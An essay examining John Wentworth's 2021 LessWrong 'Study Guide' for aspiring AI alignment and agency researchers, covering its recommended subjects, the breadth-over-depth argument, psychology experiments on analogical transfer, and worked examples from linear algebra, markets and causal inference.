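# John Wentworth's "Study Guide" for aspiring alignment researchers

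## The post, its author and its intended readers

*Study Guide* is an essay on what to learn before attempting research on "technical problems we don't understand". John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, posted it on 6 November 2021 on LessWrong, a discussion forum for people who want to reason better. He wrote it for students who hope to work on such problems, especially AI alignment and agency. He covers some forty subjects and, for many of them, lists the books and lecture courses he used himself.

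Wentworth briefly argues for knowing a little about many fields, then sorts the subjects into three tiers. The first, technical foundations, has ten entries, roughly what a demanding science and engineering college might require of everyone, such as programming, linear algebra, differential equations and introductory microeconomics. The second has fifteen and forms an imagined degree, the "Agency and Alignment 'Major'", which includes machine learning, probability theory, biology and game theory. The last has seventeen, from electromagnetism to robotics, which Wentworth found useful for modelling the world in general but less so for alignment. He gives these about a line each.

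### What the students would be working on

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. Agency is whatever makes a system count as having a picture of the world and pursuing goals in it. Nobody can say exactly, in terms of what people and rocks are made of, why people have agency and rocks don't. Agent foundations is theoretical research that seeks exact mathematical accounts of agency, for use in alignment. Knowing what it means for a large collection of numbers to have a goal would help anyone who wants to check what goals an AI system has.

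Wentworth had explained the phrase "problems we don't understand" seven months before the guide, in *Specializing in Problems We Don't Understand*. Engineers understand bridges, in the sense that enough money and labour will reliably produce one. Existing specialist methods may not produce a fusion power plant or a cure for cancer, however much anyone spends. Wentworth puts alignment and agency in the same category as fusion and cancer.

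In the comments on the guide, an undergraduate asked how to get a feel for the mathematics of agency. Wentworth doubted that anybody had good answers, but suggested starting with the question of how to calculate an E. coli bacterium's world-model and preferences directly from a low-level description of the cell, with all its reactions, concentrations and forces.

He explained the biology in episode 15 of the podcast AXRP, in an interview with its host, Daniel Filan. When a sugar cube is dropped into a tray of E. coli, the bacteria converge on it. Each cell attaches phosphate groups to sensor molecules on its surface when it detects sugar, and removes them at a regular rate. If the sugar level stays high, an adaptation mechanism returns the number of phosphate groups to its baseline, so the number tracks whether sugar is increasing or decreasing as the cell moves. The cell keeps swimming while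 sugar is increasing, but when sugar is decreasing it stops, tumbles in place and heads off in a random direction.

Biologists say that a bacterium gathers information, keeps a model of its surroundings and makes decisions in order to reach food. Their equations include only quantities of chemicals that raise and lower one another, and the biologists supply the goal after watching what the cell does. Wentworth wants a method that starts from the equations and recovers the goal and the world-model. A neural network poses the same difficulty, since anyone with access can read the numbers inside it and still not know what goal, if any, the network has. He is betting that if people can intuitively understand such systems as agents, there is some mathematics behind the intuition.

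Filan reasonably worried that a very powerful AI might look much more like an ideal agent than like a bacterium, and asked why researchers shouldn't study the ideal directly. Wentworth answered that the clues about ideal agents come from real ones, and gave an example from finance. A group of results called coherence theorems implies that if nobody can extract free money from a trader through any sequence of deals, the trader acts as though maximising the expected value of one fixed utility function, which assigns a score to every outcome. Nobody can extract free money from an ideal financial market either, yet such a market has no single utility function, because the rate at which it will swap Apple shares for Google shares depends on which of its traders got richer along the way. Wentworth takes this mismatch as a strong hint that the mathematics of ideal agents needs repair. The market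 example doesn't show whether the repaired mathematics would help anyone understand a particular AI system.

A field in this condition is preparadigmatic, meaning that its researchers do not yet share basic concepts, methods or standards. The idea comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, whom Wentworth quotes on the study of light before Newton, when each writer "felt forced to build his field anew from its foundations". Readers of alignment theory often can't tell what type of result a paper contains or where it fits, while a trained computer scientist reading about the difficulty of some computation usually can.

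Agent foundations is still in this position. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) described the work as not really mathematics or science. A response, *agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science*, found little agreement in the discussion that followed about what the field is. Fernand0's 2026 series of LessWrong posts, *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, promised some thoughts on what the field could be, "if it turns out to be something".

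Alignment is an unsettled field, so students have no standard syllabus to follow. One commenter on the guide remarked that the mathematics of agency was not yet an identifiable field, let alone one mature enough for universities to teach. Anyone who recommends a curriculum for it has to extrapolate, and Wentworth does so mostly from his own education.

### Wentworth's own route

Wentworth writes at the start that alignment researchers give wildly different advice on how to enter the field, and that the advice tends to match the route the adviser took. The guide "largely reflects my own path", and he thinks it useful for people who want to do his sort of research, which is fairly theoretical, very technical, and dependent on models and mathematics from many different areas. Students who mainly want to run experiments on current AI systems don't fit that description, though Wentworth recommends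 some hands-on machine learning even to theorists.

Wentworth studied at Harvey Mudd College, an American college devoted to science, engineering and mathematics, and never went to graduate school. He worked as a data scientist until late 2018, tried a few things over the following year, and received his first research grant in late 2019. He was already writing on LessWrong and working on some problems about agency before he quit his job.

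Wentworth's career shows that a person can do alignment research without a graduate degree, but it is much weaker evidence that a person can do it without comparable training. He says his undergraduate coursework looked "an awful lot like a PhD program", and he also sat in on half a dozen courses at schools where he had no formal affiliation. Mathematics students at Harvey Mudd, his college, typically reached real analysis and abstract algebra around the end of their second year or the start of their third. When a commenter pointed out that these are among the most advanced undergraduate courses at most universities, Wentworth conceded that his college was probably unusual.

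One person's career is limited evidence for a curriculum. Wentworth reports that when he traces his key thoughts on alignment and agency back to their sources, they come from "an awful lot of places". This is some evidence for studying widely, since he is the person best placed to know where his ideas came from. But he can't observe what he would have thought of after a narrower education, and people who studied just as widely without success don't usually write guides. The list also differs from his own education in places. He puts statistical mechanics in the alignment tier, although he skipped it as an undergraduate and calls that probably his biggest mistake of those years, and he includes a few textbooks that he knows only by reputation.

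### A sum, not a logical-and

Wentworth spent about eight hours just typing the guide, and he recognized that its length might put people off. He set two limits on it. First, he recommends studying a great deal, skipping formal prerequisites and attending extra courses only for people who are not already struggling with a more normal course load. He says the advice is "definitely not for everyone".

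Wentworth also tells readers, "You absolutely do not need to study all of this. It's a sum ..." In a sum, each subject adds its own value, so a student who stops halfway still benefits from the subjects already learned. A logical-and, a term from programming, is true only if all its conditions are true. If the list worked that way, a student who had learned thirty-nine of forty subjects would benefit no more than one who had learned none.

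The value of the subjects can't quite be additive, since Wentworth himself says that calculus feels unmotivated without physics and that physics has a large hole in it without calculus. Learning both is therefore worth more than the sum of learning each alone. He also values new combinations of ideas from distant fields, which require knowing more than one field. He needs only the looser claim that there is no point at which the list is complete. He writes that nothing "will magically click" with the last subject, and a student can stop, or start on research, at any point without wasting earlier study. Alignment researchers disagree about how early to do so.

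### Reception and the companion essay

LessWrong's moderators curated the guide. Each week they choose about three posts that they think are especially well written, insightful, instructive or otherwise important, mark them with a star and email them to subscribers. The moderator who curated this one wrote that it would be "invaluable guidance" for some people, liked that the list came with "a whole worldview", and wanted to see similar posts from other researchers at the cutting edge. Another reader thought the post was too loose to be called a guide because it was really a list of recommendations with some thoughts attached.

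The post had 324 points in a copy saved in August 2026. Votes from well-regarded LessWrong users change the score more than votes from newcomers, so it isn't a count of readers. The guide came fifth in an earlier ranking of LessWrong posts from November 2021.

The guide does not appear in *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*, which reports how LessWrong users, looking back at the year's posts, voted on their lasting value. It probably didn't qualify for the final vote. According to *The 2021 Review Phase*, a post needed at least one written review to do so, and LessWrong's archive shows none for the guide. Of the 452 nominated posts, 149 reached the final vote, including *Specializing in Problems We Don't Understand*, which finished 42nd.

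So was another of Wentworth's posts, the one at the top of that November ranking. *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* appeared on 19 November 2021, thirteen days after the guide, and finished 91st in the review. It is about working independently on grants, with one's own research agenda, and Wentworth wrote it mostly for people who already have the technical skills. He guesses that this means a graduate-level education, though not formally a doctorate, but adds that he knows at least a few people who think less than a full undergraduate degree can be enough. He refers high-school students and undergraduates back to the guide.

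He sends them with a blunter caution than the guide itself gives. He writes that any list of topics matters less than the fact that "we don't currently know what the right combination of background knowledge is". Someone with a broad technical education should therefore try working on the problem and see how it goes. A student could apply for a grant to spend a summer on a research project, and would learn first-hand which ideas help.

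Wentworth also argues in the companion essay that the learning matters because a newcomer's best chance of having a new idea is to apply knowledge that others in the field lack. His own insights into agency drew on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory, while other researchers have drawn on abstract mathematics. He warns that someone may well have already had any idea that needs only programming, some machine learning and the community's favourite blog. On that view, part of a subject's value comes from how few people in the field know it, so a popular curriculum could reduce that value. But students can choose from forty subjects and don't have to finish the guide, so two who follow it can still learn quite different things.

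## Wentworth's case for studying many technical fields

Wentworth spends only a few paragraphs of the guide on why anyone should study so widely, because he had already argued for it in *Specializing in Problems We Don’t Understand*. He claims there that a person can specialise in problems we don't understand, whatever field they come from. Bridge engineers mostly apply known methods and improve by practising them. Someone working on a problem that no known method solves has to rely on more general skills, such as building models and spotting bottlenecks.

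Together the two essays make an argument in five steps:

1. If a field's own methods were enough to solve a problem, specialists could already solve it reliably.
2. The missing ideas must therefore come from other fields. Wentworth calls them frames (ways of posing a problem) and tools (techniques for working on it).
3. Further study of any one subject brings diminishing returns. After an exposure or two, a student knows roughly what kinds of question to ask and what to look up later.
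4. The hard part of using a tool somewhere new is noticing, without a prompt, that it applies.
5. So a student should learn something about many subjects and practise carrying ideas between them.

The guide calls the resulting rule "breadth over depth".

### Where a missing idea might come from

The first step follows almost directly from how Wentworth defines a problem we don't understand, but it is hard to know which problems fit the definition. Fusion physicists may lack an idea, they may just need another twenty years with the ideas they have, or they may lack data. A reader of the earlier essay pointed out that Wentworth's examples of poorly understood problems tend to be ones where experiments are very expensive or unethical. Experiments on plasma at the scale of a power plant cost billions of dollars, and a broader education doesn't reduce that cost.

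An idea that a field lacks may not exist in any other field either. Calculus helped Newton reach his laws of gravitation, but he couldn't have borrowed it from another field because he had only recently developed it himself.

History does support a weaker version of the claim. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) list several major theories based on analogies with something quite different, including the hydraulic model of blood circulation and the billiard-ball model of gases. Other fields are a sensible place to look for ideas, which is probably all Wentworth needs to show. But the list includes only successes, so a student can't learn from it how often such a search fails.

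### Proset and the step of noticing

Wentworth uses a card game called Proset to illustrate how hard noticing is. Each card has at most one dot of each colour. The player looks for a group of cards in which every colour appears an even number of times or not at all.

Suppose the first card is red and green, the second green and blue, and the third red and blue. All three together are a solution, since each colour appears twice. A column of numbers can represent each card, with a 1 where the card has a colour and a 0 where it doesn't. Arithmetic modulo 2 keeps only the remainder after division by two, so every even total becomes 0.

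| Colour | Card 1 | Card 2 | Card 3 | Total | Total modulo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Green | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Blue | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A solution is a set of columns that sums to zero in every row. Finding such sets is a standard task in linear algebra, called finding a nullspace, and students learn to do it by row reduction. Here, adding the red row to the green row modulo 2 gives 0, 1, 1, which is the blue row, so only two separate conditions remain: cards 1 and 3 must be both in or both out, and so must cards 2 and 3. The only solution that uses any cards uses all three. With a hundred cards and a hundred colours, a player who tried every group would have to check about 10^30 groups, while row reduction takes roughly a million steps.

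Players often lay out seven cards from a deck with six colours, and such a layout always contains a solution. Seven cards can form 128 different groups, counting the empty one. In each group, every colour appears either an odd or an even number of times. Six colours allow only 64 such odd-even patterns, so two different groups must share one. If those two groups are combined and any card in both is removed, every colour appears an even number of times, because the groups had the same pattern and each shared card's dots are subtracted twice. At least one card is left because the groups were different. Linear algebra gives the same result more briefly, since seven columns of six numbers can't all be independent.

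Once someone notices that Proset is a nullspace problem, they can solve it with standard linear algebra. Wentworth concludes that a student doesn't necessarily have to be good at row reduction, since anyone who recognises the problem can look up the method. The example shows that recognising a use for a tool and carrying out the procedure are different abilities. But linear algebra fits Proset almost perfectly, and a tool borrowed for research may need a lot of alteration. Novick and Holyoak (1991) argue that solving a problem by analogy involves not only recalling an earlier problem but also mapping it onto the new one and adapting its solution.

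### Experiments on noticing

Laboratory experiments provide good evidence that people often fail to notice a useful analogy. Gick and Holyoak gave students a puzzle in which a doctor must destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays harm neither. The solution is to send many weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

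Some students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will explode if a large force passes over them, so he splits his army into small groups that converge along different roads. When the experimenters told students that the story might help, 76% of those who had read it came up with at least part of the converging-rays solution, compared with 8% of students who had not read a story.

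In another experiment, 27 students memorised three stories, including the one about the general, for what they believed was a study of recall. Of the 12 who then received a hint that one of the stories might help, 11 solved the tumour puzzle. Of the 15 who received no hint, only 3 solved it, and Gick and Holyoak thought that probably just one of those had noticed and used the connection. Both groups remembered the general's story equally well. The students could use the story when prompted, but rarely thought to try it on their own. Bauernschmidt replicated the benefit of a hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, a thesis at Purdue University.

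The result supports Wentworth's claim about noticing, though Gick and Holyoak urged caution because they had used only one target puzzle. It can't show that another field contains a solution to alignment. The experimenters wrote the general's story to match the puzzle, but nobody knows whether any existing field offers a similar match for agency.

Students who had read about the general also made fewer other suggestions for the doctor, averaging 1.17 compared with 2.12 among students without a story. Of the students without a story, 28% proposed protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with only 2% of those who had read about the general. This may be a reason to know several frames, since a person who knows only one that fits may stop looking for others.

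Practice at comparing examples seems to help, at least briefly. In a 1983 study, Gick and Holyoak had students read two stories with converging solutions and write down how they were alike, and more of them then solved the puzzle unprompted. In *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) found that 47% of students who compared two stories reached the solution without a hint, against 16% of those who read both without comparing them. Each group had only 19 students.

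The benefit disappeared when Catrambone and Holyoak put half an hour of unrelated work, or a week, between the stories and the puzzle. Unprompted success fell to between 6% and 11%, about what they would expect from people who had never seen the stories. They restored some of the benefit, even after a week, by using three stories, asking detailed questions about them and rewording the puzzle to make its similarity to them clearer. A student could copy the extra examples and questions, but nobody rewords a research problem to hint at its answer.

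### How much depth noticing takes

These experiments make one part of Wentworth's argument harder to accept. If people overlook a story they memorised half an hour earlier, a single course taken years ago may not come to mind when it's needed.

His own record in linear algebra suggests the same. He read three textbooks on it, took two courses, and then took two more in the closely related subject of linear systems. He says that it took him "many passes to learn well", far more than the first exposure or two. Later passes can still be worthwhile even if each teaches less than the last, especially in a subject that so many others use. Some of his may not have been worth the time, since the only one of these resources he strongly recommends is a set of lectures by Stephen Boyd. But Wentworth also says that he learned to recognise problems like Proset by trying linear algebra on the financial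 markets and on factoring large numbers. His experience is therefore weak evidence that a quick pass is enough to recognise a use for it.

When a reader of the earlier essay asked how deeply to study each subject, Wentworth suggested being lazy. A student needs to understand a subject well enough in advance to recognise when it applies, but can put off the rest until a problem requires it. This is a better rule than counting exposures, though it is hard to follow because students don't notice when they miss a chance to apply a subject.

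One commenter on the guide wanted more depth and advised picking one topic, or at most two or three, and taking it to an extreme, because past a certain point the subject suddenly looks different. The commenter's example was the theory of formal grammars, which classifies sets of strings by how powerful a machine must be to recognise them. Any program that reads a file is such a machine, so a maliciously written file is in effect a program for it to run. Some file formats give an attacker indirect access to a simple form of memory, and more complicated ones are "basically freely programmable". Someone who knows the theory this well can guess how easily an attacker could exploit a file format. The commenter added that people who study only the basics may be training themselves not to look at details.

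This advice is compatible with most of the guide, since a student can go very deep in one subject and still sample twenty others. But it counts against the view that studying one subject deeply is just a worse use of time than sampling several. If a subject's most useful insights come late, the returns from studying it don't fall steadily, and a student who always stops after the introduction will miss those insights.

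### Practising on unsolved problems

Wentworth doesn't think coursework alone teaches people to notice things. His main remedy is to keep a list of 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and try each new frame or tool on at least one of them. His own list used to include fusion energy, ageing, beating the financial markets and genetically engineering a dragon. He chose most of his college classes because they seemed relevant to a problem on the list.

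The evidence on this practice is mixed. Gick and Holyoak had 20 students work on the tumour puzzle for ten minutes before reading the story about the general, while 17 others read the story first. Having the problem in mind didn't help. Without a hint, 35% of the first group found the solution after reading the story, compared with 41% of the second. In Christensen and Schunn (2005), however, participants spontaneously used clues to problems they had earlier failed to solve. Neither experiment tests what happens when someone keeps a problem in mind for years.

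Wentworth's second rule is to "be able to model anything". He advises students who meet a system they couldn't describe mathematically, even in principle, to study a field that has good tools for it, if one exists. He argues that intuitions about one problem often come from another system, and nobody can predict which. A person who can model anything can turn whatever analogy occurs to them into mathematics. He also uses both rules to screen out subjects that seem very general but rarely help, including, in his view, much of advanced mathematics.

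Wentworth's last rule is to study a lot. He recommends using textbooks and lectures from other universities, and working through a book on a subject before the college course begins, so that the course is a second exposure.

How well a student must learn something depends on what they want it for. Someone who wants to write programs needs long practice. An introductory course in fluid mechanics may be enough for a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation meant to be right within about a factor of ten. A quick pass through statistics can reveal pitfalls the student would never have thought to check for. People also study a field to learn its jargon, or to tell its experts from its quacks.

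Wentworth thinks ordinary exercises suit only some of these purposes, since they mostly train people to carry out a method already given in the question. He suggests describing a problem in everyday language and asking which keywords to search for, or describing a malfunction and asking which test to run next. Another exercise is to find a use for an idea that is unlike any use the student has seen. Wentworth says this exercise led him to apply coherence theorems to financial markets.

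Wentworth admits that, apart from course assignments, he has "never made heavy use" of exercises. He designed these exercises to imitate what he had ended up doing while working on hard problems, and thinks they would probably build similar skills faster. The story-comparison experiments give some reason to agree, but they also suggest that a student should compare several examples and return to them later.

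### Questions that come before any technique

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments on the earlier essay that Proset is a well-defined problem, whereas the pioneers of computer science faced questions such as what a computation is. Recognising that a technique applies looks much less useful for such questions, because nobody has yet stated a problem to apply it to.

Wentworth agreed that finding and formulating good problems is an important skill he hadn't highlighted. He thought working on many poorly understood problems would build it, particularly if a student looks for obstacles shared by several problems. Shimi replied that simplifying a well-posed problem is different from extracting a well-posed problem from a vague one, and suspected that there are far more general techniques for simplifying.

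Wentworth disagreed, at least for problems where current approaches fail. His example was P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mathematicians can state it precisely and have proposed many related questions, but he thinks these mostly keep whatever made the original hard. Really simplifying the problem means working out how to divide it up, which is as vague and conceptual as anything the pioneers faced.

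This is a good defence of his view that the two skills are alike, but it weakens Proset as an illustration. If even a precisely stated problem like P versus NP needs to be divided up in a new way, spotting a familiar technique may be a small part of the work. Asking what an agent is seems much more like asking what a computation is than like playing a card game. For such cases, Wentworth advises building intuitions by trying examples, seeing where proofs fail and looking at similar real-world systems, then translating those intuitions into mathematics without adding assumptions. For instance, someone who believes only that a quantity rises between 0 and 1 shouldn't write it as x². Wide study still helps on this account, mainly by supplying systems to compare.

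### Unusual combinations in published research

In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), Uzzi and three co-authors offer evidence on whether combining distant ideas increases scientific impact. They analysed 17.9 million papers from all scientific fields. For each paper, they recorded the journals of every pair of works in its reference list. They then checked whether each pair of journals appeared more or less often than it would if citations were shuffled at random, and counted the pairs that appeared less often as unusual.

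A paper counted as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited eight years after publication. Among papers from 1990 to 2000, the hit rate was highest, at 9.11%, for those that mixed mostly very conventional pairs with a few unusual ones. It was 5.82% for papers that were conventional throughout, 5.33% for those that had unusual pairs without the strongly conventional core, and 2.05% for those with neither.

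This partly supports Wentworth, since unusual pairs went with more hits at every level of conventionality. But the papers that did best were more conventional than about nine in ten others. Uzzi and his co-authors note that Newton fits the pattern, because he presented his laws of gravitation in accepted geometry and not in his new calculus. A researcher who wanted to imitate these papers would learn one field thoroughly and bring in a little from elsewhere, which is closer to the commenter's advice than to breadth over depth.

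The study can't show that wide reading caused the success, since able scientists may both read widely and write better papers. Citations also measure how much other researchers used a paper, not whether it solved a problem they couldn't. The result is also hard to apply to alignment, because a preparadigmatic field has little conventional work for a newcomer to build on. *How Atypical Combinations of Scientific Ideas Are Related to Impact* (Mukherjee, Uzzi and colleagues, 2017) repeated the analysis for geography, but the same four researchers conducted both studies, so this wasn't an independent check.

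Unusual combinations can also come from a team rather than one widely read person. Uzzi and his co-authors found them in 49.7% of papers with three or more authors, compared with about 36% of single-author papers. The teams' other references were no less conventional than those of solo authors. A student who doubts they can learn twenty subjects could learn one or two and find collaborators who know others.

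## The recommended subjects and what each is for

The foundations in *Study Guide* mostly teach a student to write down a model of something and calculate with it. Most of the "major" provides either examples of agents or mathematics for describing them.

### Foundations

Wentworth recommends more than one programming course, ideally in very different languages, because each language encourages its own habits of thought. His minimum is C or C++, Python and a dialect of LISP, and he suggests Harvard's CS50 for the first. He thinks the main reason to study data structures, the standard ways of arranging information in a computer's memory, is to learn to make Fermi estimates of how long a program will take. A processor does roughly a billion simple operations a second. If a program looks for matches between two lists of a million items each by comparing every pair, it makes a trillion comparisons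 and takes about a quarter of an hour. If it first puts one list in a hash table, where finding any item takes about one step, it needs a few million operations and finishes in well under a second.

Linear algebra is for modelling anything with many dimensions. Wentworth says that in practice, most matrices contain either the derivatives of a function with many inputs or data in which someone is looking for correlations. Mechanics and differential equations, which describe how a system changes from moment to moment, made the biggest difference to what he could model. He could describe only small parts of the world mathematically before he learned differential equations, and most of it afterwards. He used MIT's lectures for differential equations and has heard that the Feynman Lectures are excellent for mechanics.

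Convex optimization is one of Wentworth's strongest recommendations among subjects that aren't already standard. It is the study of how to find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. On such a function, a point that no small step can lower is the lowest point overall, so a computer can find it reliably even with a great many variables. Linear algebra became a standard course in the United States only in the 1950s and 1960s, and he expects convex optimization to become one within another fifty years. He recommends that everyone learn it from Stephen Boyd's lectures, which also cover about half of what he wants from multivariate calculus.

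Wentworth has similar hopes for Bayesian probability, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief that a person revises as evidence comes in. He couldn't vouch for a beginner's text, and one commenter suggested Richard McElreath's course *Statistical Rethinking*. Any introductory microeconomics course will do, though he prefers a mathematical one. Students also need to be comfortable writing proofs, because alignment theory involves proving things.

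### The imagined degree

| Subject | What it is for | Wentworth's main source |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory AI | A first look at search and other methods | Norvig and Thrun's online course |
| Causality | Turning intuitions about the world into probability models | Pearl's books |
| Jaynes | Careful foundations for Bayesian reasoning | *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, at least chapters 1–4 and 20 |
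| Information theory | Turning intuitions about agents into mathematics | MIT lectures; Cover and Thomas for reference |
| *Gödel, Escher, Bach* | Thinking about self-reflection | The book itself |
| Machine learning | Understanding the inside of AI systems | A course that builds them from scratch; Andrew Ng's old lectures |
| Algorithms | Telling easy computations from hard ones | Bellman on dynamic programming |
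| Numerical algorithms | Simulation, and general lessons about modelling | None named |
| Biology | Examples of evolved agents | Alon's *Design Principles of Biological Circuits* |
| Economics | Models of many agents trading | A graduate course, or the N economists problem |
| Game theory | Agents with different information or conflicting aims | Rasmusen's *Games and Information*; Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* |
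| Control theory | Systems that keep something steady | Bellman; lectures on underactuated control |
| Dynamical systems | Chaos, in which tiny differences grow large | A course on nonlinear systems |
| Statistical mechanics | Another view of probability and information | No beginner's text named |
| The Sequences | General concepts for reasoning | Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on LessWrong |

Wentworth warns against machine learning courses that only teach students to run ready-made software. He says most of the value for theoretical work comes from understanding what happens inside the software. Older courses are useful because students had to work out by hand the derivatives that software now calculates.

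Wentworth recommends numerical algorithms partly for ideas that apply well beyond computing. For example, a condition number measures how much a calculation magnifies small errors in its inputs, and any model of the world is worth checking for the same sensitivity.

Rasmusen's book is about games in which the players know different things. One such game is the principal–agent problem, in which an employer hires someone who knows more about the work and may want something different. The employer has to find terms that make it worthwhile for that person to do good work. People who delegate work to an AI system are in a similar position, and Wentworth says the book covers "exactly the right set of topics". Schelling's book is about threats, promises and bargaining, including the advantage a player can gain by visibly giving up the option of backing down.

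The last tier also includes mathematical finance, partial differential equations, and complex analysis, though Wentworth has got little use out of complex analysis.

### Why biology and economics are there

Evolution has produced agents that nobody designed, and biologists can study how they work. Alon's book shows that, to a surprising extent, the circuits in living cells follow design principles that people can understand. Neither evolution nor ordinary training selects for being easy to understand, so this is encouraging for anyone who hopes to find goals inside a neural network.

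Wentworth gave a related example on AXRP. Organisms are consistently made up of fairly separate modules, and Filan and others have found something similar in neural networks. Wentworth would like theorems about when selection produces modules, but he doesn't think researchers have the right definition of a module yet.

Economics provides mathematics as well as examples. Wentworth thinks a successful theory of agency will very likely involve market-like structures. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, which another researcher based on conversations with him, Wentworth's character complains that alignment researchers don't understand "the most basic theory of agents". For students who want to learn the mathematics of markets the hard way, he sets the N economists problem. Each of N economists arrives at a bar with some goods and a utility function, and the student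 must work out who owns what after they trade.

### Two economists and two goods

Suppose A has 6 units of a good called x, and B has 6 units of another called y. A always spends half of their wealth on each good, while B spends a third on x and two-thirds on y. Let y cost 1 and x cost p. A's goods are then worth 6p, so A spends 3p on x. B's are worth 6, so B spends 2 on x. The market balances when total spending on x equals the value of all the x there is:

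3p + 2 = 6p, so p = 2/3.

| | Wealth | Spending on x | Units of x | Spending on y | Units of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The same answer comes out of a problem with no buying or selling in it. People with these spending habits act as though A maximises ½ log x + ½ log y and B maximises ⅓ log x + ⅔ log y. Now imagine a planner who multiplies each person's utility by their wealth, 4 and 6, and divides the goods to make the total as large as possible. The total is

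2 log x_A + 2 log y_A + 2 log x_B + 4 log y_B,

where x_A is the amount of x that A gets, and so on. The best division shares out each good in proportion to the numbers in front of the logarithms. The two people get equal amounts of x, which is 3 each, and they split y two to four, exactly as the market did.

This is a convex optimization problem, because each extra unit adds less than the last and the total has only one peak. Solving it also gives the prices, which are the rates at which a little more x or y would raise the total. At the best division, they are 2/3 per unit of x and 1 per unit of y.

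*PDHCG* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the general version of this result to calculate prices for very large markets. It applies directly when buyers have fixed budgets. When people bring goods, as A and B do, their wealth depends on the prices, so the calculation has to start from a guess of their wealth, find prices and repeat with a new guess. If the first guess is that A and B are equally rich, the price of x is 0.714, then 0.674, and soon settles at two-thirds.

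The example also illustrates, with numbers, Wentworth's point that a market need not have a single utility function. He couldn't give such an example off the top of his head on AXRP. If A had started with the 6 units of y and B with the 6 units of x, the group would own the same goods, but x would cost 3/4, because A, who likes x more, would now be richer than B. QuantEcon's online lecture *Supply and Demand with Many Goods* allows for this with the qualification that a competitive market solves a planner's problem "for a given distribution of wealth".

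A price here is a derivative, a measure of how much one more unit would help. Backpropagation, the method used to train neural networks, also calculates derivatives, which measure how much a small change to each weight would reduce the network's error. *Price recursion is the rational theory of reward*, written at MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, develops the analogy and names Wentworth among the people who had noticed it. The connection makes Wentworth's bet on market mathematics more plausible, but it is still far from a method for finding the goals of a real network.

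### Finding causes from correlations

Wentworth writes that people can deduce causes from correlations, as long as they have more than two variables. Suppose a lawn gets wet when it rains and when a sprinkler runs, and the sprinkler is on a timer that runs regardless of the weather. Records of rain and wet lawns show that the two are correlated, but not which causes which. Adding records of the sprinkler helps, because they show that rain and the sprinkler are each correlated with a wet lawn but not with each other. If the wet lawn caused both, or if rain wet the lawn and the wet lawn set off the sprinkler, rain and the sprinkler would tend to occur together. So if there are no hidden factors, rain and the sprinkler must be separate causes of the wet lawn.

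The deduction treats a lack of correlation as a sign that there is no causal link. A commenter on *Study Guide* pointed out that two effects can cancel. Let H be a hidden quantity and N be random noise, independent of each other and each with variance 1, and let

B = H + N and C = B − 2H.

Raising B by one raises C by one, so B affects C. But substituting for B gives C = N − H, and the covariance of B and C is the variance of N minus the variance of H, which is zero. Someone who can't see H would find no correlation between B and C. Faithfulness is the assumption that effects don't cancel like this. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) repeats an older medical example. Contraceptive pills can cause blood clots, but they also prevent pregnancy, which causes clots too, so the two effects could in principle cancel.

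Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption*, explain that no finite amount of data can distinguish an exact balance from one that is close enough. The usual defence, that an exact balance would be an extraordinary coincidence, is therefore not enough. If C were B − 1.9H, its correlation with B would be about 0.05, and a researcher would need more than a thousand observations to tell that from zero. Soares and colleagues suggest assuming only that a weak correlation limits how strong the causal effect can be, and using past experiments to estimate the limit. This is more cautious, but it requires experiments on similar problems.

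The commenter added that the defence also fails when some process pushes a correlation towards zero. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) shows that control systems do this routinely. A good heating system keeps a room at nearly the same temperature all winter. Its output strongly affects the room's temperature but hardly correlates with it, because the temperature barely changes. The output instead correlates closely with the weather outside.

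This is a serious exception for anyone studying agency, because something that keeps a quantity steady is about the simplest agent there is, and a researcher who looked only at correlations could overlook the quantity it controls. Wentworth's claim is right with the assumption added, and studying control theory, which he also recommends, is a good way to learn where the assumption fails.

### Skipping pure mathematics

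Wentworth advises students to skip the core courses in real analysis (the rigorous theory behind calculus), abstract algebra and topology. He considers the first analysis course mostly useless except as practice in writing proofs. One commenter objected that these subjects are the fundamentals of modern mathematics and that even applied work needs them. Wentworth replied that the introductory courses spend a lot of time on fairly boring material, and that later courses usually review the useful parts. He would rather pick up analysis along the way, in theoretical mechanics or mathematical finance.

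Another commenter disagreed mainly about abstract algebra, and would study it right after calculus and linear algebra. It had taught them to see symmetry as whatever stays the same under certain operations. They also valued a few definitions from topology, such as the boundary of a set, which make precise an idea that is obvious but hard to define. Researchers hope to do something similar for agency. But this commenter had little use for most of the rest, and wished for a single book of the best concepts from many fields, so the two differed little in practice.

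Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, sees more uses for pure mathematics. Algebra may help define what a concept inside a neural network is, while analysis and geometry may explain which of the many algorithms that fit the training data a network will learn. But Levine wants to recruit mathematicians who already know these fields, so it doesn't follow that a student should first spend a year on each.

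For logic, a commenter recommended a serious course on Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Wentworth replied that the concepts matter but that proving everything carefully is "extremely tedious".

One of Levine's examples gives some support to both. Two programs play a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Each program can read the other's code, and cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Although this looks circular, Löb's theorem implies that the proof exists and both programs cooperate. The theorem states that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement. The statement that both programs cooperate meets this condition, because if it had a proof, each program would find the proof and cooperate.

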